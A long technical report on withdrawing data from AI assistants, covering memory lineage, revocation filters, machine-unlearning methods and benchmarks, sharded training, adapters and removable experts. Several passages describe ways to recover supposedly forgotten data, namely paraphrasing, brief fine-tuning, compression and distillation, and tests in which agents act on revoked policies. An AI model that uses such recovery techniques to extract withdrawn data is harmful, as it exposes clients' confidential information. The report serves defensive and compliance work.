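Many existing memories have no record of their sources. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can discard the sources along with the detail, which leaves later deletions with no links to follow. If a gateway logged when the assistant opened each document, the company can partly make up for this by hiding every memory written during or after the first session that used the folder until someone has checked it. This will hide many harmless memories, but they are easy to restore.

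### Facts that other records reveal

Even complete lineage doesn't cover facts the assistant can infer from records unconnected to the folder. Suppose the team calendar has an entry for 1 July that reads "client's first day without a contract". Nobody copied that entry from document 212, so the algorithm correctly leaves it alone, but the entry still reveals the date that the company removed from B and C.

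*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It contains 456 secrets written into 15 long fictional conversations, averaging 2,893 messages each. At least one message states each secret outright, and about eight others, spread over weeks, imply it, though none of these is enough to reveal it alone.

In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The assistant could still infer this from four facts: the company hired the firm, a particular woman owns it, she is married to a particular man, and he is the finance chief. Two messages support each fact, and either is enough, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of messages reveal the secret. The assistant has to delete the original statement and at least one message from every combination. It can do this with the fewest deletions by removing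 the statement and both messages for any one fact, since the inference needs all four.

The researchers tested five memory designs with four language models. After each deletion, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the secret, once letting it use the memory system's own search and once giving it every surviving record that came from the original statement or the supporting messages. The table shows the results for the simplest design, which stores messages word for word and retrieves them individually.

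| What the researchers deleted | Correct answers using the system's search | Correct answers given the surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The messages stating the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Also the ten messages most similar to the request | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| Also ten messages that a model chose from the 20 most similar | 8–11% | 41–46% |

After the last of these deletions, the assistant would appear to have forgotten roughly nine in ten secrets, but anyone who retrieved the right records could still recover more than four in ten from its memory. Across all five designs, 39 to 76% of secrets remained recoverable after this deletion.

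Ten deletions should have been enough, since no secret required more than five. But the software chose the 20 candidates by their similarity to the request, so they included only about half of the supporting messages. A message about a dinner with the finance chief's wife does not resemble a request about hiring a firm. In the example, the model found and deleted one message for each of two links, which broke neither link. With 30 candidates, it could have broken the hiring link, but it left one of the two messages in place. It succeeded with 50.

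Deleting all 20 candidates instead of ten helped little, while choosing ten from 60 candidates reduced recovery by 12 to 24 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, following the names of people and firms from one record to the next, which could have found the missing messages in this example.

These figures do not measure how often real memories reveal secrets, because the researchers planted the supporting messages. BEMULA adds little evidence. Only 13 of its requests concerned inferred facts, such as how long a user had lived at an address, which could be worked out from the address and the date of the move. A system could pass either by deleting the underlying facts or by declining to make the inference.

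The company also has to decide whether an inference is a problem. It withdrew the assistant's access to a folder but not to the calendar. If the assistant works out the contract's end date from the calendar, it has not used the withdrawn permission. If the date itself must be kept from the assistant, the company also has to restrict the calendar entry, and someone who knows the client should look for other records that reveal the date.

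### Marking records or destroying them

The algorithm's last line allows either deleting or archiving the affected records. Many memory systems use soft revocation, which marks a record as invalid but keeps it. This works only if something checks the mark before the agent reads the record.

Shen and colleagues tested this with nine scenarios in which an organisation had replaced a policy. For example, an old policy might let one reviewer approve a software release, while the new one prohibits it. They put both policies in an agent's memory, marked the old one as revoked, and asked the agent to make a decision. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine language models.

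Two of the five memory systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the revoked policy, and both ranked it above its replacement. Graphiti did this by default. Mem0 did it only because the researchers had turned off its default filter, and with the filter on it produced no unsafe actions. Combined results for the two systems were:

| Protection | Trials with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| A prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
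| A check on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The prompt helped little because the agent received only the text of the two policies, without the mark or the dates. It was told to disregard the old policy but couldn't reliably tell which one was old. The filter doesn't depend on the model's judgement because it keeps the old policy from reaching the model.

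These were outdated policies, not personal data, so the 43.1% does not predict how often an assistant would reveal a client's details. The comparison between protections is more useful, because a record that the store withholds cannot influence the agent, whatever it is about.

Someone still has to set the mark. When the researchers described the policy change in ordinary text and left the systems to detect it, Zep recorded the revocation in six of the nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. The other three systems never recorded it, so mem0's filter would have had no marks to use. Applications could not filter by Zep's marks either, because Zep did not expose them.

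A filter can also miss what an agent wrote after reading a revoked record. In another test with Graphiti, an agent acted on the old policy and the researchers saved its decision as a new memory. The filter removed the old policy but not the decision, which had no mark. Later agents on related tasks took the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of runs. When Graphiti selected what to save, it kept few of these decisions, and the rate of unsafe actions was 8 to 13%. The decision is a derived copy, like a summary, so the company's lineage records should include the assistant's notes about its own actions.

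Shen and colleagues note that keeping revoked records supports audits and shows what the system held at an earlier date. If the assistant gave a customer wrong advice at 08:45 on Monday, an investigator may need the summary it relied on. The company can also undo a mistaken revocation by removing the mark, whereas a deleted summary may be impossible to reproduce exactly.

The filter protects the text only if every program that reads the memory applies it. A tool without the filter, or a stolen backup, exposes the text again. Some systems reduce a memory's priority over time, which is weaker still because, as Ding and colleagues note, someone can still retrieve it with the right question. They also note that erasure conflicts directly with logs that nobody can alter. A company that may have to erase a client's data should keep that data out of such logs and record only that a deletion took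 place.

Hard deletion can still leave data behind. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. As with embeddings, deleted records can also remain on disk and in backups. Ameur and colleagues' own system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying one source's key makes every memory derived from that source unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. In a test with 71 forgotten secrets, an attacker who had every file and all the current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own key, and none from Linera.

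Encryption does not help with a secret that also appears in an unrelated message, or with text that someone copied out of the system beforehand. Destroying a key also removes access for everyone who shares the store.

For Monday's withdrawal, the company should use a filter at the memory store to hide the affected memories from the assistant, and archive them where only authorised staff can read them. It should also set a date for deleting the archive, because a summary of the client's contract is still confidential even when nobody is using it. If the client had demanded erasure, the company would have to destroy the summaries and their backups at once, except for anything the law required it to keep.

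## Removing data from a trained model

The company can hide one memory from the assistant or delete one passage from the search index because each is a separate item that software can find. The support model, which the company fine-tuned on the client's 400 documents, contains no such items.

### Why there is no entry to delete

During fine-tuning, the model reads a stretch of text and predicts each next word. The training software measures the error in these predictions, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Different documents adjust many of the same weights, so the model has no separate entry for document 212. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a company can treat its training data, but not the model, like a database. Deleting document 212 from the training data prevents later models from learning from it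 but doesn't change the existing weights.

The weights also have no access list, because the model uses the same weights to answer every user's question. Software around the model can identify the user, but it can only allow or refuse use of the whole model, or inspect the answer afterwards.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Researchers define removal by comparison with a model that never saw the data. Call the training data D and the part to remove, the forget set, F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. The definition therefore compares how likely each outcome is. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models:

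```
Pr[unlearned model is in S] = Pr[model retrained on D without F is in S]
```

Approximate unlearning allows a margin, set by two small numbers, ε and δ:

```
Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ
Pr[retrained model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in S] + δ
```

If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome that retraining would produce 10% of the time must occur about 9% to 11% of the time after unlearning. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning (*The Unseen Threat*, 2026).

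The guarantee quickly becomes very weak as ε increases. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) derives an upper limit on how well an attacker could identify the forgotten examples, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). With δ at zero, the limit rises from about 0.1 when ε is 0.1 to 0.92 when ε is 1.

The support model is an easier case than most because the documents were added during fine-tuning. If the company kept the version from before fine-tuning, it can repeat the fine-tuning without the 400 documents, or go back to the old version if the fine-tuning used no other material. Either option is exact unlearning, provided that the old version had never seen the documents. Other methods matter when nobody kept a clean version, or when the data was part of the model's original training, which may be too expensive to repeat. *Rewind-to-Delete*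 (2024) offers a compromise, which is to return to a version saved late in training and continue from there without the data. The paper includes a proof that this achieves approximate unlearning.

Neither definition requires the model to become unable to answer. If a press release in the remaining training data gives the contract's end date, a retrained model could state it, and a perfectly unlearned model should be able to as well. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this kind of removal "untraining" and would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole subject or behaviour, including examples not listed for removal.

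The company has to decide which of these it wants. After untraining the 400 documents, the model may still be able to discuss the client because it also trained on emails and tickets. Untraining a document that the model had barely memorised may require almost no change to the model. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments in which methods that could remove corrupted examples when given a complete list failed badly when researchers had found only some of them.

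### How the main methods work

Most methods start from the trained model and continue training it towards a different goal. The simplest is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. On its own this can damage the rest of the model, so researchers usually add a second term that keeps the loss low on a retain set, a sample of the material the model should keep:

```
minimise:  −(loss on forget set) + λ × (loss on retain set)
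```

The number λ sets how strongly the second term counts. Each update changes the weights, written θ:

```
new θ = θ + η × (gradient of forget loss) − η × λ × (gradient of retain loss)
```

A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and η is the size of the step.

Suppose a toy model has three weights and has to complete two sentences with "June". The client's contract "ends on 30 June", which the model should forget, and an office notice about closing on 30 June should stay. The model's score for "June" is s + c in the contract and s + n in the notice. The weight s is common to both, since "June" often follows "30". Both scores start at 1.386, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns into a probability of 80%. The gradient of each loss is the probability minus one, or −0.2, for each weight in the score. With η and λ both set to 1, one update does the following:

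| Update | Change in s | Change in c | Change in n | "June" in the contract | "June" in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Raise the forget loss only | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 73% | 77% |
| Also lower the retain loss | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 77% | 83% |

The retain term protects the notice but slows the forgetting, because the two terms pull s in opposite directions. In a real model, far more of the weights serve several purposes. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to eight billion weights, in which unlearning worked poorly whenever the target knowledge and harmless skills relied on the same weights.

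Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. In the toy model, the gradient grows from 0.2 towards 1 as the probability of "June" falls, so each step pushes harder than the last. Negative preference optimization (NPO) corrects this. It adapts a technique for training models on people's preferences and treats the forgotten text as an answer to avoid:

```
loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (new probability / original probability)^β)
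```

With β set to 1, the push starts out as strong as gradient ascent's and weakens to 18% of that strength by the time the text's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. A variant called SimNPO removes the comparison with the original model.

Another method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal representations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. RMU picks a layer and trains the model to minimise:

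```
(distance from forget-text numbers to a fixed random target)²
  + α × (distance from retain-text numbers to their original values)²
```

The later layers then receive something close to noise when the forgotten subject comes up, and their usual input the rest of the time.

In distillation, researchers first apply one of the methods above, then train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the altered model's predictions. The new model should not learn what no longer appears in those predictions. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that this made forgetting harder to reverse. But the new model received as many training steps as the original had, which removes most of the saving over retraining. Distillation also depends on the altered model still working well. *DUET* (2026) reports that when a model damaged by gradient ascent was distilled, the new model had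 the same damage and still had not forgotten properly.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Three benchmarks from 2024 shaped most of this research. TOFU fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tests whether the model can forget some of them. MUSE uses news articles and books and scores the model on six criteria, including whether it still copies the text and whether it has kept its other knowledge. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cybersecurity hazards, and a lower score counts as forgetting.

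*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that much of this work measures something other than unlearning. WMDP has no defined forget set, so there is no model retrained without the data to compare against. MUSE uses a retrained model as the baseline for privacy, but for copying and knowledge it treats lower scores as better. TOFU includes the comparison with a retrained model, but several later papers that used TOFU omitted it. Without that comparison, a model can score perfectly by refusing every question about the subject.

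In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined the three benchmarks in one framework and tested the measurements themselves. They trained 30 models on the forget set and 30 without it, then checked how well each of 12 measurements told the two groups apart and whether a good result survived compression and further training. The most reliable measurement was extraction strength, which scored 0.85 out of 1 and reflects how much of a text the model needs before it can complete the rest. Tests for whether a text was in the training data separated the groups well, but compression easily distorted their results. A successor, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), applies the same approach to models that handle images as well as text.

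Dorna and colleagues then compared eight methods on TOFU. The table shows four of them beside a retrained model. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term.

| Model | Forgetting | Usefulness | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
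| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because a model never trained on a fact can still rate the right answer as plausible. A score far above that is a fault because it reveals which data someone tried to remove. GradDiff, at 0.97, does much worse on the forgotten questions than a model never trained on them, and the privacy score penalises that difference. RMU's loss of usefulness would matter a great deal in a support model. The order of the top methods is less certain, because combining the scores differently produced a very different ranking.

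### How much comes back

Rephrasing a question can be enough to recover a fact. Dorna and colleagues cite experiments by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised some unlearned models' scores tenfold.

Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can also depend on the format of the question. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut a model's open-ended answers to hazardous requests by 91.4%. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about computer attacks fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The researchers concluded that they had mainly taught the model to refuse. If the support model behaved the same way, it might decline to say when the contract ends but still pick 30 June from a list of four dates.

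Further training is a harder test. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to process 100 successive deletion requests on Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. They then briefly fine-tuned it on the forgotten texts, which were computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. The table shows the model's accuracy for two sizes of update.

| Material | Original | After unlearning | After further training |
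|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, smaller updates | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Retained, smaller updates | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Forgotten, larger updates | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Retained, larger updates | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The first row alone would be weak evidence, since the model might have relearned the forgotten texts. The second row is stronger evidence because accuracy on the retained material also recovered, even though the further training did not include it. The model must have kept both the forgotten and the retained material and lost only the ability to show it. Larger updates made the loss permanent but ruined the whole model.

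Another test rules out the possibility that the model learned the facts again from scratch. Researchers make a model forget a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and ask it about the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods allowed more than 88% recovery on this kind of test. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites the most thorough set of attacks on WMDP models, in which unlearning proved no more robust than ordinary safety training.

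Newer methods make forgotten knowledge harder to recover. Xu and colleagues obtained lasting forgetting by changing only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after training on unrelated data. Accuracy on the retained material also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%, and they did not test this method against further training on the forgotten texts themselves. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) claims only greater resistance to recovery, because a strong enough attack recovered the knowledge after every method it tested, including its own.

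Compression, which companies use to make models cheaper to run, was once an alarming test. It rounds each weight to one of a few values. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.51 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth makes both 0.5 and cancels the change. Recent results are more mixed:

- With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding weights to 16 possible values raised the score for forgotten knowledge by 9.4 points on MUSE's news articles and lowered it by 5.4 on its books.
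- *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 150 unlearned models and found that compression often lowered scores on some measurements.
- With *RepSelect* (2026), neither compression nor training on harmless text brought back more than 0.1 points of answer probability. Fine-tuning on closely related text remained the strongest attack.

Routine maintenance could restore part of what the company removed from the support model, for example if the company fine-tunes it next month on new tickets about the same client. Anyone who relies on unlearning needs to repeat the tests after every update.

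### One request after another

A company with many clients will receive more than one withdrawal request. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), a single deletion by gradient ascent did little harm to Llama-3-8B, but when requests came one after another, the model's accuracy on the material it should have kept fell rapidly over the first 25.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains why the damage builds up. Removing one client's documents also weakens what the model learned from similar documents. When the next client withdraws, the model has already partly forgotten that client's data, so an update of the usual strength is too strong. The paper proposes a method, ALKN, to avoid this. But in the experiments for *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), ALKN did not maintain both forgetting and usefulness as requests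 accumulated, and the newer paper's own method did better.

Other methods reduce one problem but create another. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model treated with SimNPO lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was meant to keep over four requests. An added term that kept the forgotten and retained texts apart inside the model reduced the loss to 3.0%, but the forgetting grew weaker with each request. The best result comes from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), whose method stayed close to retraining on forgotten questions through five rounds of 80 TOFU examples, though that is a short test for a model that may be in use for years.

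The company can avoid the problem of unlearning from an already unlearned model by keeping the version from before fine-tuning and a list of withdrawn documents. Every month or so, it fine-tunes that version again on all the remaining documents. Bogen and colleagues mention such batching as a way to limit retraining runs. Between runs, the company has to control who can use the old model.

### Removal, suppression and inference

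The best-known criticism of unlearning as a legal remedy is a paper by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, who include lawyers and computer scientists. They argue that people use "unlearning" to mean both removing data from a model's weights and suppressing it in the model's answers, and that achieving one does not achieve the other.

Suppression leaves the data in the weights, so it would not satisfy a law or contract that requires removal. Removal does not guarantee what the model will produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's holiday photographs of the character.

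A model can also infer a fact that was missing from its training data. Suppose the company retrains the support model without the client's folder, but keeps the contracts of 50 similar clients, nearly all of which end on 30 June. If an employee enters the client's name and trade and asks when the contract probably ends, the model still answers 30 June. To prevent such answers by removing data, the company would also have to remove the other 50 contracts, which would make the model much less useful.

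Bogen and colleagues add that changing a model can't control what people do with harmless-looking answers, and that both removal and suppression tend to affect material nobody meant to touch. They still want judges and policymakers to treat unlearning as one imperfect effort among several, but they doubt it will ever deliver full compliance.

Yoon and colleagues accept the distinction and would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the data. In their view, a retrained model that still answers from authorised data has not failed, because the definition does not require it to stop answering. They add that if the support model learned from the client's letters how to settle invoice disputes, exact unlearning must also remove that skill, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. A method that keeps the skill may be useful, but it has not removed the data's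 influence. A 2026 survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, similarly gives separate names to deleting a source, deleting a stored copy, blocking an answer and changing the weights.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue instead for limits on what a model produces, such as a maximum rate of leaked private information. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data and is guaranteed not to reveal them than one that never trained on the data but might reveal them anyway.

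One argument is that models with similar weights can behave very differently. Suppose a model has weights a and b, and its output for an input x is a × b × x. If a is 1,000 and x is 1, changing b by 0.01 changes the output by 10. This is a good objection to methods that only measure the distance between two sets of weights. It does not apply to the formal condition, which compares how likely two procedures are to produce each kind of model. If those probabilities are about equal, the two procedures also produce each kind of answer about equally often.

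They are right that retraining does not guarantee safe answers, as Bogen and colleagues also argue. But the statistical guarantee in their proposed alternative depends on future questions resembling the ones used to set the limit, and someone trying to extract a contract will ask unusual questions. The guarantee also covers only the system that the company tested, and anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain them or remove the controls.

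The dispute matters less once the company knows what it owes the client. If the client objects to any use of its documents, stopping the model from revealing their contents does not meet the objection. If the concern is that a competitor might learn the contract's terms, the model's answers matter most, and the company has to test them even after retraining.

Perfect retraining can also harm people whose data remains. For some specially chosen tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct nearly all the others by requesting deletions and observing the retrained results (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*). This is a theoretical result, not an attack on a support model, but it is a reason not to publish a new version after every deletion request.

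### Downloaded weights and models trained on the answers

Unlearning changes only the copy that the company works on. If a contractor downloaded the support model on Friday, the contractor's copy still holds everything the model learned from the folder. The company can ask the contractor to delete that copy but has no technical way to force it. Anyone who downloads the unlearned version can also try to recover the data with further training, without the company seeing. For openly released models, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* concludes that unlearning after training cannot yet support a safety case by itself.

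The data may also have passed into other models. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, called the student, by training it on the large model's answers. If the support model quoted document 212 in some of those answers, the student has trained on the quotation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) warns that this indirectly exposes the student to the original training data.

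The choice of training examples for the student greatly affects how much it memorises. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student memorised 706 training examples. The researchers removed those examples and trained a new student from the same large model, which had seen them all. The new student memorised only four examples.

That result is encouraging but does not rule out leaks. Some student models learn from the large model's full list of probabilities for each next word, which contains more information than the word it chose. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) showed that a student can pick up memorised data this way even when the researchers held that data back from its training. Most of those experiments used very small models, so the size of the risk for a commercial model is unknown.

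The company should therefore list every model that trained on the support model's answers, and treat each as a derived copy. If it kept the training examples, it can search them for the client's details. If it did not, the safe course is to retrain each student model on answers from a clean support model.

### Choosing a remedy for the support model

| Remedy | What happens to the data in the weights | Who is affected | Cost | Main weakness |
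|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one user or program | Stays | Only that user or program | Very low | Someone else can pass on the answers |
| Output filter | Stays | Whoever the filter covers | A check on every answer | Misses paraphrases and inferences |
| Unlearning | May remain in a recoverable form | Everyone | Some training, then repeated tests | Further training can restore the data |
| Retraining from a clean version | Gone, unless other training data repeats it | Everyone | Low for a fine-tuned model, often prohibitive for a large model's original training | The model may still infer the facts |
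| Retiring the model | Gone once the company deletes every copy | Everyone, for every task | Loss of the whole model | Other people's copies survive |

Unlearning and retraining would be the wrong remedies for Monday's withdrawal, because they would also take the documents away from employees who are still allowed to use them. The company should instead stop the assistant from calling the support model, directly or through another tool. If the assistant needs a support model for its other work, it can use the version from before fine-tuning.

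A filter is weaker, for the same reasons as filters on copied text. It must also recognise the client's information to block it, so the company has to keep some of that information in the filter, as Bogen and colleagues note. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) describes a more elaborate control, which uses two auxiliary models to adjust the main model's predictions as it writes. This leaves the main model's weights unchanged but requires running three models at once, although the researchers can also train the adjusted behaviour into the main model. A company could apply such a control to some users and not others, which it can't do by changing weights that all users share.

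If the client had demanded erasure, the company should have taken the support model out of service at once, fine-tuned a clean version without the 400 documents, and deleted the old weights and their backups. Using separate modules or splitting the training set into parts could have reduced the work, but the company would have had to plan this before training. Unlearning is a reasonable stopgap only if the clean version is not ready and the service cannot stop, and the company should tell the client that the data may still be recoverable.

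Retiring the model permanently makes sense when the company can't retrain it and a leak would cause serious harm. Regulators sometimes require a company to delete a model. The company then also has to find the copies on test servers and employees' laptops, since each one still contains what the model learned from the folder.

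## Training models so that data can be withdrawn later

The company could have avoided most of the trouble with the support model by deciding before training which material to put in the weights.

### What belongs in the weights

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies get into this position by training one model on data from several departments, each with its own access controls, and letting people with different permissions use it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) adds that combining such a model with retrieval makes leaks more likely.

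The alternative is to leave the documents in a store and check permission each time the model needs a passage. The company can choose between the two by considering:

- **How likely a withdrawal is.** Every client contract ends eventually, whereas the company owns its product manuals.
- **Who may see the material.** If some of the model's users may not see a document, it should stay out of weights that serve them all.
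- **Whether the model needs a fact or a skill.** A model can look up a contract's end date. It learns how to calm an angry customer from many examples, and those can feature invented clients.
- **How much accuracy retrieval would lose.** This varies by task, so the company has to measure it.

Retrieval can also improve accuracy. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each task. The model's score for completing factual statements rose from 28% to 76%, but its score for writing accurate biographies rose only from 15% to 20%. They observed that small models often use retrieved passages poorly.

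The client folder should have stayed in the store because the company was always likely to lose permission to use it, some people aren't allowed to read it, and it is useful mostly for the facts it contains.

### Training in shards

If the company does want to train on data that someone may withdraw, it can limit how much of the model each document affects. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

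1. **Shard.** Divide the training data into equal parts, with each document in only one.
2. **Isolate.** Train a separate model on each shard, and pass nothing between the models.
3. **Slice.** Within each shard, add the data in stages and save the model before each new stage.
4. **Aggregate.** Put each question to all the models and combine their answers, for instance by majority vote.

To delete a document, the company finds the shard and slice that contain it, returns to the version of that shard's model saved before training on the slice, and continues training without the document. This is exact unlearning, because the document never influenced the models trained on other shards.

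Suppose the support model had trained on 8,000 documents, 400 from each of 20 clients, in 20 equal shards. Deleting one document means retraining one model, or about 5% of the work. If 20 requests arrive together and fall on shards at random, the expected number of shards affected is:

```
20 × (1 − (19/20)^20) ≈ 12.8
```

Each shard has a 36% chance of being unaffected by all 20 requests, so the company has to retrain about 13 models. With 60 requests, it would have to retrain 19. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the saving disappears at about three requests per shard.

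When a client leaves, the company has to remove 400 documents at once. If it had assigned documents at random, each shard would contain about 20 of them and all 20 models would need retraining. If each client had its own shard, the company could delete one model and retrain nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues recommend grouping data that people are likely to withdraw. Slicing helps less. It saves at most a third of a shard's retraining on average, though it saves more if the data most likely to be withdrawn goes in the last slice.

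Sharding can reduce accuracy because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, processing 39 deletions was only 1.4 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images greatly reduced the loss, to about four points on a smaller image task with ten shards. The support model also started from a trained model, but it writes answers rather than labelling pictures, so its loss may be different.

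SISA is hard to apply to large language models. Twenty language models would have to combine their predictions for every word, whereas image classifiers can vote just once on a label. Storage is also a problem, because 20 shards of 50 slices produce 1,000 saved models, which would take up about 14 terabytes for a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical for large language models because of the resources needed to save, retrain and run the models.

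That paper also reviews a variant for recommendation systems that retrains only small add-on modules. It answers as fast as a single model but uses a lot of memory and handles large datasets poorly. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) instead proposes replaying the training run exactly, but without the deleted data. The replay has to repeat all the training after the model first used that data, so it saves little if the data came early.

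### One adapter for each permission group

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model. Fine-tuning then changes only the adapter, so everything the model learns from the client folder ends up in a separate file. *AC-LoRA* describes a company chatbot with a separate adapter for each dataset that has its own permissions. For each question, the software selects adapters that the user has permission to use and whose training documents resemble the question.

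This lets one base model use different weights for different users. At 09:00 the software would stop loading the client's adapter, and employees could keep using the assistant. If the client demanded erasure, the company would delete the adapter and its backups.

This works only if the company keeps the adapters separate, without merging one into the base model or training one on another's answers. The same people must also be allowed to read all the documents used to train an adapter. If Tom loses access to one of the 400 documents, the company has to deny him the whole adapter or retrain it without that document.

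*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a method for unlocking adapters with a key in the user's prompt. In tests on sets such as the Enron emails, models leaked far less personal information when the key was wrong or missing. According to the paper, the key controls which adapter is used but not what the adapter has learned. If an adapter had trained on two clients' documents, a key for one client would expose both. Users can also copy a key, so it is safer for the company's software to choose the adapter based on the user's verified identity.

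*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to dividing a model's weights by permission, arguing that it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general abilities without making the model worse. Experiments with larger modules have measured how much accuracy a model loses.

### Removable experts

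*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. Each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each piece of text.

The researchers first trained a public model with seven billion weights. Each data owner then freezes a copy and trains one new expert alongside it on private data. Every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, so the owners can combine their experts later without sharing data. In the study, the researchers acted as the owners, using collections such as mathematics, code and news. The table shows scores out of 100 for a version with experts in mathematics, code and educational text.

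| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo with three added experts | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Trained on pooled data, same computing | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Trained on pooled data, twice the computing | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

The last model used as much data as FlexOlmo, so keeping the data separate lowered the average score by 3.7 points and the code score by almost ten. FlexOlmo did slightly better on average than a pooled model trained with the same amount of computing, which was enough to train on only half the data.

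In a larger version with seven added experts, removing the news expert lowered the news-writing score and had little effect on unrelated tasks. Removing an expert should also remove nearly all the influence of its owner's data, because training on that data changes only the expert and its entry in the router.

The exception is the best version, which adds a final step that adjusts the whole router while every expert is in place, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. If an owner leaves after that step, the remaining router entries may still reflect the removed expert. The company could repeat the step after each removal or skip it, but skipping it lowered the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

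Shi and colleagues also measured how much training text someone could extract while an expert was in use. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations of each. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert. It was 0.1% for the public model, which had not been trained on the documents but could complete some predictable text. The public model's rate suggests how much text could still be extracted after the expert was removed, but the test did not include FlexOlmo without the expert.

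Other designs leave more of the withdrawn data's influence in the model. In *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), the merged model averages the weights outside the experts, so an owner's contribution stays in that average after the expert is removed, unless the software recalculates it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts but follows their removal with a light round of approximate unlearning, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model.

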